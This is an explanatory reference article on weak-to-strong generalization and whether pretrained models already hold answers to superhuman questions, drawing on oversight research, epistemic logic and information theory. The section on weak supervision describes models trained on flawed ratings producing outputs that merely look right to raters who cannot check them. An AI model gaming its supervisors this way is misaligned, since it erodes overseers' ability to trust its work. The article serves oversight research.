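# Whether superhuman tasks would have latent answers inside pretrained models

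## Weak supervision, strong models and what they already know

Large language models pick up a great deal of general knowledge while learning to predict text, and people supervise them by judging their output. Some proposals for supervising future systems that outperform people assume that the model already holds the right answer before anyone trains it for the task, so a supervisor who could never have found the answer can still get the model to give it. Researchers disagree about how widely this assumption holds. It is much easier to accept for a question that an encyclopedia answers than for a theorem nobody has proved or a drug nobody has tested.

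### Teaching and eliciting

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts a very large body of data, mostly human text, one fragment at a time. After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect, to make the fragment that actually came next a little more likely. Spelling, grammar, facts and habits of argument all help with prediction, so the weights come to encode something of each. Post-training covers all later changes developers make to the weights, including fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behavior they want, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores.

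Post-training can teach a model something new, or it can get the model to show knowledge or ability it already has, which is called elicitation. Suppose a pretrained model has processed a large library of French and English, including translations. If someone types a French sentence and wants it in English, the model may well continue with more French, because French mostly follows French in its data. A developer then fine-tunes it on two hundred pairs of sentences, and from then on it translates, even when a sentence contains words that occur in none of the pairs. Two hundred pairs contain far too little French to teach the language, so they only specify which of the model's abilities the developer wants.

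If the two hundred pairs instead come from a language absent from the pretraining data, the model can learn the words in the pairs but little else. The developer then has to teach the model nearly everything it will be able to do in that language. When researchers write that a model "knows" French, they usually mean only that its weights encode enough for the ability to appear after light prompting or training.

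### Where human judgment runs out

Most chatbots learn how to respond to users through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare the chatbot's replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones the raters would prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. This works well as long as raters can tell good replies from bad ones.

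OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem of weak supervision with an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater cannot reliably tell whether the program follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The rater can still give ratings, but they will contain mistakes, and training on them rewards code that looks right to someone who cannot check it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses nearly the same example and suggests that the problem may not stay theoretical for long, because models already generate vast amounts of code.

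One response is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having other models criticize the code or by breaking the problem into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Burns and colleagues instead left the supervisor weak and asked whether a strong model would do better than the flawed labels it learned from.

### The experiment of December 2023

Nobody could run that test with superhuman models, because none existed for the broad range of tasks at issue. The OpenAI team instead used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The strong model might simply copy its supervisor's errors, since the labels contain them. But pretraining should already have given it good internal representations of the task, in which case the labels need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". In the plain-language announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization*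 (2023), the team wrote that "we just need to elicit their latent knowledge".

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers, then have it label a fresh set of examples. This is the weak supervisor, and its labels are often wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, which the team took as a measure of everything the large model knows about the task.

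If the student beats the supervisor that labeled its training data, the result is weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the version of the study that they published at a machine-learning conference, write its extent as a fraction, the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

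In a hypothetical example, the weak supervisor gets 70% of test questions right and the strong ceiling is 90%. A student that reaches 80% has recovered 10 of the 20 points between them, so it scores 0.5. A student at 86% scores 0.8, and one at 72% scores 0.1. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would stay at 70% and score 0, even though it had fitted its training labels better than any of the others.

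The measure is relative, so when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, a high score may represent a gain of only a point or two. Step 3 also requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues had them because they chose tasks that people can grade, and they acknowledged that no such answers would be available for tasks beyond human evaluation.

The models were from the GPT-4 family, pretrained but not post-trained, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The team tested them on three kinds of task: 22 standard language datasets converted to two-way choices (covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and other areas), chess puzzles in which the model must find the best first move, and the reward modeling used for ChatGPT.

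Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On the language datasets, plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 fine-tuned on correct labels. In chess, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, and larger students recovered less from a given supervisor. In reward modeling, which of the three tasks is closest to how companies supervise their assistants, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

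The team then added an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective. In its simplest form, it replaces each label with an average of the supervisor's label and the student's own current prediction, rounded to true or false. If the supervisor puts the chance that a statement is true at 60% while the student leans towards false, the new target with equal weights is 30%, the average of 60% and zero. Training now pushes the student further towards its own prediction. On the language datasets, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The method relies on the student's leanings after pretraining being better than its supervisor's labels, and on these datasets it worked when the student was large enough.

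The basic effect has held up outside OpenAI. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a model with half a billion weights to supervise one with eight billion, and found positive recovery on all 21 datasets where any was possible. The confidence loss did better than the standard objective on 16 of the 21. The team considered this weak evidence and noted that, given OpenAI's results, little benefit would be expected at that size. There is also some theory for why pretraining matters so much. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that a student can outdo its supervisor if pretraining has already placed it close enough to the solution. The supervisor's systematic errors then determine where the student's gains level off.

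### Two caveats from the team itself

Burns and colleagues listed two ways in which their setup differs from the real problem, and both could make their results look too good.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes imitation saliency as one way its experiment differs from supervising a superhuman model. A concept's salience to a model is how readily the model picks it out when nobody specifies which concept is meant. A human supervisor's labels always fit at least two concepts, "the correct answer" and "the answer this person would give", which differ only where the person is wrong. GPT-4's supervisor in the experiment was a small language model. GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing but presumably very little by such models, so its supervisor's typical mistakes were not an obvious pattern for it to imitate. Larger students also agreed less with their supervisor's errors, as one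 would expect if those errors were unfamiliar to them. Imitation was therefore "an easier failure mode to avoid" in the experiment than it will be later, because a superhuman model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. Theorists had already described the general problem, calling it eliciting latent knowledge.

The second caveat is pretraining leakage. Strong models may do well in such experiments because their pretraining data contained human-level answers. One of the 22 language datasets consists of simple science questions, and the team thought it highly likely that similar questions, with answers, had appeared in the pretraining data. If so, the strong student was partly recalling what people had written, which made the answers easier to elicit with weak labels. No such text exists for superhuman performance. The team wrote that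 "superhuman knowledge might be more latent", for example because the model had learned it from raw data without ever seeing anyone demonstrate it, and that it might then be harder to elicit. They offered one image-recognition experiment, with a student that had seen no labels in pretraining, as a proof of concept that elicitation can still work when knowledge is latent.

Later experiments have dealt with part of this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, made sure that a model could not solve their test sets just by memorizing pretraining data. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to judge which of two chat replies is better, and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic reported that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but that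 a trial on one of its production models brought no significant gain. The 0.97 should also be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Ruling out memorized items also does not rule out human-level knowledge, because people already rate chat replies and check answers to competition problems, and write about both at length.

The phrase "more latent" also implies that superhuman knowledge is present in the model and merely harder to reach, when the model may contain no answer at all.

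### Implied by the data, or still to be discovered

On one view, human text already implies the answers to most of the questions a superhuman model would face. All of that text describes a single world, so a model that predicts it well has to encode much of what connects the descriptions, including connections that no single reader could notice. Being superhuman would then mostly mean having learned from more text than any person can read and being able to use all of it at once. The judgments that matter for supervision should be among the easier cases, since, as Burns and colleagues reasoned, a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. A weak supervisor's labels would only need to show the model which question to answer.

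The opposing view is that the tasks most worth calling superhuman require discoveries nobody has made, which no corpus contains. David Silver, a key developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton made a similar argument in 2025. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit". A model could have absorbed all of published chemistry and still not contain the fact that a particular new compound cures a disease, because that fact is not in the literature. Even when a proof follows from axioms in every textbook, someone still has to find it. On this view, pretraining gives a model the means to make discoveries, which come later from long computation, trial and error under a reward, or experiments.

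The right approach to oversight depends on whether the pretrained model already has the answer. If it does, the supervisor can be weak. The research problem is then to find labels and training methods that bring out the model's best judgment instead of its imitation of the supervisor, and experiments like OpenAI's measure progress on roughly the right thing. If the model doesn't have the answer, better elicitation cannot produce it. The supervisor then needs either a way to check the work the model has done since pretraining, such as a proof checker or a laboratory result, or a way to track what the model learns during that work. This second situation may be growing more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas the models in OpenAI's 2023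 experiment had only been pretrained.

The confidence loss trains the student to trust the answer it already favors over a poor label. This improves accuracy when the student's answer reflects real knowledge, but when the answer is a guess, the training makes the student more confident in it, and a supervisor who cannot judge the answer will not be able to tell.

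## What it means for an answer to be latent

Whether a pretrained model could encode an answer or only produce a guess depends first on how the answer relates to its training text.

### Recorded, implied, computable, observation-dependent

A recorded answer is one that appears explicitly in the training data. For example, many reference works give gold's melting point as 1,064 degrees Celsius, so a model that has learned to predict them will usually produce that figure when asked.

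An implied answer can be inferred from the data in a few steps, or by pooling many examples, but is stated nowhere in them. For example, across thousands of health forum posts, people who take a certain allergy pill might complain of vivid dreams slightly more often than other people do. Even if nobody has ever written about this correlation, a reader who could take in all the posts at once could find it.

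A computable answer is one that known facts or rules determine but that takes a long search or derivation to find. The rules of chess determine how any position ends if neither side makes a mistake, but nobody knows whether the starting position is a win or a draw. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, estimates that perfect play on an ordinary board would take roughly 10^60 steps. A machine running 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36.

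An observation-dependent answer is one that nothing yet known settles, so someone has to take a measurement or run an experiment. One example is whether a compound that no chemist has made would damage the liver. Chemists can guess from related compounds, sometimes well, but related compounds differ, so finding out means making the compound and testing it.

The four definitions are relative to what people have observed so far and to the computation available to them. One could argue that the answer to the liver question also follows from the laws of physics, so a large enough computer could find it by simulating the compound, without a laboratory. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) mention a general version of this argument in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which is that synthetic data could replace all natural data if a computer could in principle simulate the processes behind it precisely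 enough. But a simulated liver needs a starting state, which someone would have to measure, and no existing computer comes near the precision required.

### What the data contain and what the model has

None of these definitions refers to a model, so they don't settle whether a particular model has represented an answer. A model has represented an answer if its weights and activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes an input) already encode it, so that a readout requiring little computation can recover it.

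A model may not represent a recorded answer. If a fact appears only once, in an obscure thesis, the model may process the thesis during pretraining and keep no usable trace of the fact. A model can also represent a computable answer if earlier training did the computation and left the result in the weights. It can encode at most a guess at an observation-dependent answer, though the guess may turn out to be right.

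This makes the phrase "the data contain the answer" ambiguous. It can mean that the text states the answer, that someone with unlimited time could derive it from the text, or that a model trained on the text has learned it. The rules of chess imply the best move in every position, but a corpus that includes those rules states very few of those moves, and a model trained on it learns very few. So even if human text implies most of what a superhuman model would need, a weak supervisor can only draw out what the model already represents or can work out with little computation when asked.

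### Knowing the rules without knowing the move

Philosophers met this problem long before there were language models, when they tried to write down a logic of knowledge. The usual approach uses possible worlds: an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Among the principles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* is one that every model of this type has to accept:

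K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq)

Here Kp means that the agent knows p. In words, an agent who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q.

Let p be the rules of chess together with a position on the board, and let q be the statement that moving the queen to h5 wins by force. If q follows from p, then "p implies q" is true in every possible world, so the agent knows it. She also knows the rules and can see the board, so by the principle above she knows the winning move. By this reasoning, every beginner would play perfectly, and anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

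*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque 1984) separates two notions of belief. Explicit belief covers what an agent actively holds to be true, and implicit belief covers everything that follows from it. Levesque wanted a basis for systems that store facts and answer questions from them, and he thought the possible-worlds account was a poor fit for such systems and hard to compute with. In his terms, a chess player believes the rules explicitly and the best move only implicitly. But implicit belief does not distinguish a conclusion one step away from a conclusion 10^60 steps away.

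Philosophers of logic have a related argument about whether deduction ever gives anyone new information. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes Carl Hempel, who held that a mathematical theorem asserts "nothing that is objectively or theoretically new" compared with its axioms, although people may find it surprising. Michael Dummett objected that, on such a view, anyone who acknowledged the axioms would already know all the theorems, which he called nonsense.

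The logician Jaakko Hintikka gave an answer that is more useful here, accepting both sides and distinguishing two quantities, depth information and surface information. *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* (Hintikka, 2005) explains that a statement carries information by excluding possibilities, but it is not always obvious which ones it excludes. Some look open until someone draws the inference that rules them out. Surface information takes these merely apparent possibilities into account, while depth information ignores them. To someone who has just learned chess, it looks possible that perfect play from the starting position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but two of the three are merely apparent. Working through the game would increase her surface information but not her depth information. Hintikka proposed to measure surface information by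 how difficult it is to eliminate the apparent possibilities.

D'Agostino and Floridi object that Hintikka's original account covers only some deductions. Under that account, ordinary reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" is wholly uninformative, although computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems in general. D'Agostino and Floridi grade deductions by how far they rely on virtual information, meaning temporary assumptions that the premises do not contain. For example, if a delivery comes on Monday or Tuesday and the shop is open on both days, a person can conclude that the shop will be open for the delivery by first supposing that it comes on Monday, then dropping that and supposing Tuesday. Harder problems require suppositions inside suppositions. For any fixed depth of nesting, a computer can do the reasoning in a feasible time, but the time needed grows with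 each level allowed.

Philosophers have not agreed on how to solve the problem of logical omniscience. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, build a logic in which the content of a sentence includes its topic as well as the conditions under which it is true. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, argues that the problem is broader and deeper than earlier work recognized.

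### A number and its prime factors

Many people can check in their heads that 43 × 37 = 1591, because the product is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. But if they are asked for the prime factors of 1591, they have to search. If they try the primes in order, the first one that divides 1591 is the twelfth, 37.

Aaronson takes this example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The answers to the two questions have the same content, so it seems odd that a person could know one and not the other. Aaronson responds by treating such knowledge as having a fast method for a whole family of questions. People have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring. He claims only that this gives a clear account as the questions grow without bound, not that it solves logical omniscience in general.

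A computer can multiply two three-hundred-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method would recover them from the product in any practical time on existing machines, even though the product completely determines them.

Claude Shannon's information theory does not measure that difference. Consider a simpler question about the product N of two large primes: what is the last digit, D, of the smaller prime? Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so someone who knows nothing about N has 2 bits of uncertainty about D. Someone who knows N and has unlimited time can factor it and remove all of that uncertainty. By Shannon's measure, N therefore contains 2 bits of information about D, however large N is.

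A predictor that used only the last digit of N, however, would gain 0 bits. If N ends in 1, the primes may end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9, so the smaller one could still end in any of those four digits.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure that reflects this. They fix a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information, or V-information, is

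I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's measure. For the digit D, it is 2 bits when V includes a predictor that can factor N, and 0 bits when every predictor in V uses only N's last digit. If N has six hundred digits, then as far as anyone knows it is close to zero for any predictors that people could run today.

Now suppose that somebody does factor N and hands over the two primes. The usable information about D jumps to 2 bits even for the simplest predictor. Shannon's measure cannot rise in this way. Under a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation t applied to X can increase the information X carries about something else:

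I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Xu and colleagues use RSA encryption to illustrate the difference between Shannon information and their own measure, V-information. The encrypted text carries as much information as the plain text for an observer with unlimited computation, who could break the encryption by factoring, but almost none for a real reader until somebody decrypts it. Xu and colleagues therefore describe V-information as violating the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) more cautiously describes a feature computed from the data as creating no new information and only making existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality still holds for Shannon information and V-information is a different quantity.

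### Cheap readouts

Usable information also explains why the definition of a represented answer requires a readout that takes little computation. A model must encode the digits of 1591 somewhere in its activations to respond to the number. In Shannon's sense, those activations carry complete information about the prime factors, whether or not the model has done any factoring. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation encoding something in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of total information about it but little usable information.

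If a researcher trains a second network to read a number's factors out of the model's activations, and that network is powerful enough, it can take the digits and factor the number itself, so its success is not evidence that the model did. Aaronson makes a similar argument about some philosophers' claim that a waterfall, suitably interpreted, computes chess moves. Using the waterfall to play chess would require a procedure for translating positions into states of the water and those states back into moves, and that procedure would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. Success with a simple readout, such as a weighted sum of the activations, is much better evidence that the model factored the number.

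### What training extracts

Finzi and colleagues apply the paradox to models that learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules and the learning procedure both have short descriptions, so by Shannon's measure, and by the related measure of the length of the shortest program, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet its weights take up megabytes and encode openings and the relative values of pieces. Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computation, who could work out the result of the training run from its description.

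Their alternative, epiplexity, is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, among programs that run within a time limit. The total counts both the program's length and the bits still needed to specify the data with the program's help. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can extract. The remaining bits look like noise to such an observer, even if a short rule generated them.

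They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step under a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbors. They trained language-model networks to predict what a random starting row becomes after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly, but there was little to learn. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on and extracted a good deal of structure. Under rule 30, they made no progress.

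Under Rule 30, a cell is on in the next row if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbor is on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is on. Going from the first row to the last takes 64 × 48, or 3,072, applications of the rule, which a laptop does instantly. The starting row and the rule fully determine the final row, and the training data contained a great many worked examples, but the networks did not learn to use any of this. In a separate experiment with only eight steps of the same rule, a network did learn to predict the final row as well as possible. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of steps, but they are consistent with it mattering.

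The order of the data can also affect how much a model learns, even when the datasets imply the same answers. A model that reads two primes and then their product only has to multiply, whereas a model that reads the product first would have to factor it to predict the primes. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games from the website Lichess in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. Both formats contain the same games and so the same Shannon information. With enough computation, the networks extracted more structure from the board-first format, which is harder to predict.

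### A working test

The test that follows is this reference's own and has no standing in the literature. To place a question with respect to a given pretrained model, estimate what it would take to get the correct answer out:

1. how much computation, beyond what one short reply uses;
2. how many labels before the model responds correctly to new cases;
3. how many new observations that nobody has yet made.

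An answer that needs even one new observation is observation-dependent, however much computation or labeling is available. Otherwise, it is recorded or implied if it needs little computation, and computable if it needs a lot. Only computation done after pretraining counts. Finding the link between the allergy pill and vivid dreams requires processing thousands of posts, but pretraining may already have done that, in which case the model can report the link in one reply.

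The number of labels limits how much a model can learn from them. Two hundred yes-or-no labels carry at most 200 bits, so a model that is trained on them and then correctly answers ten thousand unrelated yes-or-no questions did not learn those answers from the labels. The inference is weaker when the answers follow a simple pattern, because two hundred labels may be enough to teach the pattern from scratch. One check is to train a copy of the network with random weights on the same labels. If the copy also learns to answer correctly, the labels were enough to teach the task without pretraining.

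A chess endgame gives a borderline case. White has a pawn on a4 and a king too far away to help, Black's king is on f5, and it is Black's move. The question is whether Black can stop the pawn from reaching the far end of the board and becoming a queen. Someone who knows only the rules has to search up to about four thousand lines of play, because Black has up to eight king moves at each of four turns. A player who has read a chess manual imagines a square with one side running from the pawn to the end of its file, and checks whether the king can step inside. It can, by moving to e5, so Black catches the pawn.

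The answer needs no new observations, and a few labels would make it clear what the question is. The amount of computation needed depends on what the model has learned. The answer is implied for a model that has learned the manual's rule, because it is one step from something recorded. For a model that has only the rules of the game, it is computable with a small search. Aaronson gives a numerical example of the same situation. Testing whether a large number is composite is hard for a person in general, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 sees at once that it is composite.

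No particular number of steps separates computable answers from merely implied ones. Aaronson likewise finds no sharp boundary between what people know right away and what they could know after significant thought. The number of steps needed also falls when somebody does the search once and publishes a shortcut, as writers of chess manuals did, because later models can learn the shortcut from the text. As developers let models work longer before replying, the models can also compute more answers that they have never represented.

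## How predicting human text can yield knowledge no one person has

The argument that human text already implies the answers to most superhuman questions has four premises:

1. What people write depends on the world they write about, so predicting it better requires capturing more of that world.
2. The pressure to predict better does not stop at the ability of the people who wrote the text.
3. Training takes models past that ability on at least some questions.
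4. People can use the model's better predictions as answers about the world, and not only as forecasts of what somebody would write.

If all four conditions hold for a question, a pretrained model may represent the answer even though nobody whose writing it learned from could have given it. Most disagreement is about how well training achieves this in practice.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

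Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a hash followed by the plaintext it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short, scrambled string. This is quick to do, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Whoever posted the pair started with the text, but a model reading from left to right has to predict the text from the hash, which no person could do.

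Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, also gives more ordinary examples. Researchers write a paper's results section after running the experiment, but the model has to predict the results from the methods. It also has to predict essays that took days to write, one fragment at a time, with a small, fixed amount of computation for each fragment. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that learning to predict text means learning "to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

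A model can predict a person's mistakes without being as error-prone as that person. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human players' moves, including their blunders, based on their ratings. The study collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Retraining only the model's final layer, which turns its internal activations into a move, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. So a model that predicts a novice's mistake can already have most of what it needs to avoid it. The knowledge was still human-level, because Maia-2 had also learned from strong players and already predicted the best move for them in these positions.

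Yudkowsky did not claim that GPT models would succeed at his hardest examples, and he wrote that they obviously would not factor products of large primes. Some readers objected that the lowest loss an objective permits is a poor guide to the loss a particular system reaches, which depends on its architecture and limited computation. One defender agreed but read the post as claiming only that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. On that reading, the post refutes the idea that models must stop at human ability because humans wrote their data, but it does not show that any particular superhuman skill will appear.

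Which skills a model learns probably depends on how often they help it predict text and whether a partial version helps too. Suppose reversing hashes would save 30 bits of surprise on one text fragment in a billion, or 0.00000003 bits per fragment on average. A slightly better sense of how experiments turn out might save only a hundredth of a bit, but on one fragment in a thousand, which is over three hundred times as much on average. Half a method for reversing a hash also predicts text no better than none, so training can't reinforce partial progress. The networks that made no progress on 48 steps of Rule 30 may have had the same difficulty. A slightly better grasp of a scientific literature, by contrast, improves predictions slightly right away.

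### Adding up weak sources

Pooling judgments from more and more writers can gradually produce answers more accurate than any one writer's. Suppose 101 people each judge whether a statement is true, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. Ten thousand independent judges who are each right only 51% of the time reach about the same figure. This is one reason to expect that a model trained on more text than any person could read may have knowledge that no single writer has.

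The result depends on the judges making mistakes independently. Suppose each judge is still right 60% of the time on average, but 60% of the questions are easy and 40% are misleading. Each judge gets 90% of the easy questions right and 15% of the misleading ones. The majority is then right on almost every easy question and wrong on almost every misleading one, so it scores about 60%, the same as a single judge, and adding judges doesn't help.

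A language model pools its sources in a similar way. It gives each possible continuation of a text a probability, and after good training that probability matches the share of writers who would have continued that way. Choosing at random according to these probabilities reproduces the mixture, errors included. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model used like this cannot beat its best source. If k experts contribute equally on every question, the model's average score R is the mean of theirs:

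R(model) = (R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)) ÷ k

A mean is never larger than its largest term. To do better, the model has to favor its most probable continuation. Users can make it do this by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model gives the most common answer every time.

If 30% of players find the winning move in a chess position and the other 70% split evenly among seven different mistakes, a move drawn at random from the players' choices wins 30% of the time. A model that predicts those choices almost always plays the winning move at a temperature near zero. But if 30% find the winning move and 40% make the same tempting but mistaken capture, the low-temperature model almost always makes that capture and does worse than the random draw.

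Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the moves of online chess games, written out as text, without giving them the rules. They left out games by players above a chosen rating. A model trained only on players rated up to 1,000 played at roughly 1,450 to 1,500 at a temperature near zero, and a model with a limit of 1,300 also reached about 1,500. The model with a limit of 1,500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes scattered errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the lower temperature helped a lot, which is consistent with it removing occasional blunders. All these ratings are far below the best human play, which AlphaZero surpassed without learning from human games.

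Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea to factual knowledge, using invented facts that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and many false ones, and fine-tuned a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only a fifth of the facts, the model completed over 80% of them correctly. The experts' false beliefs were scattered at random, so the true answer was usually the most common one even though most statements were false.

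People often share misconceptions, but Abreu and colleagues show that a model can avoid some of these if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. A model that learns equally from both on both subjects also scores 60% when it draws answers at random. If each instead writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 84% (0.9 × 90% plus 0.1 × 30%). In the experiments, models reached near-perfect accuracy by learning from experts who each knew 1% of the facts, provided there were many experts and they wrote mostly about their own fields.

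Some superhuman tasks are like the jury whose members make separate mistakes. For example, many people have each recorded a little evidence about the allergy pill's link to vivid dreams, or about which of two crops does better in a dry year, and their errors are mostly unrelated. Guessing an author's gender by adding up many faint cues in their style is probably similar.

Long tasks made of ordinary steps may also qualify. Someone who has a 95% chance of getting each step right will complete a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. As long as people make mistakes at different steps, a model that takes the majority's choice at each step could complete the task almost every time, which would be superhuman reliability.

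Other tasks are like the jury with misleading questions. Until the 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, so a vote among them would have favored that answer by a wide margin. A bacterium turned out to cause most ulcers. Case notes from those years might have been more useful than the doctors' opinions. If patients who took antibiotics for something else also saw their ulcers heal, those observations would not depend on the doctors' theory. Pooling the observations in a corpus may therefore correct an error that pooling its opinions would repeat. But when nobody's attempt at a task is any good, as with an open problem in mathematics, there may be no correct answer to pool.

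### Predicting what studies will find

Research results are a good place to look for superhuman prediction, because the literature records thousands of outcomes that experts could not reliably have foreseen. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench, built from 200 abstracts that a neuroscience journal published in 2023. For each abstract, an expert wrote an altered version with a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases" and adjusting the rest to fit. The model's task was to pick the real one. Luo and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the text of each version and counted the better-predicted one as its choice, so the model did not have to state or explain an answer.

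On average, the models were right 81.4% of the time and 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. Counting only the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on an item raised the human average only to 66.2%. Models with seven billion weights did about as well as larger ones. Models post-trained for conversation did worse than their purely pretrained versions. The abstracts that were difficult for the models differed from those that were difficult for the neuroscientists, but were much the same from one model to another.

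Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the abstracts. One of their checks compared how predictable a passage is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. This showed no sign of memorization, but the values were similar for scientific articles that were in a model's training data and articles that were not, so the check would probably have missed a paper the model had read once. They ran a stronger check by training a small model from scratch on the neuroscience literature, leaving out preprints and the test items, and it also beat the experts.

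The models may also have benefited from hints in the wording, since authors write the opening of an abstract after they know the result. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, which means they were using the rest of the abstract. They could have been relating the method to the result or picking up hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. This is consistent with the models relying mostly on regularities across a whole literature.

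The advantage is smaller elsewhere. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast the effect sizes in a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled experts. Its aggregated forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

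In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when they could look up earlier papers. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, GPT-4.1 predicted 77% of 1,585 later ones correctly. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so GPT-4.1's gain also depended on something it already had, whether knowledge of the field or a better ability to learn from examples. On 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have memorized, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was 63.6% accurate.

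On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), though the sample is small. The individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins, so for the most part they seem to have had little information to pool. The researchers did find that many experts shared a bias toward overrating ideas with complicated mathematics.

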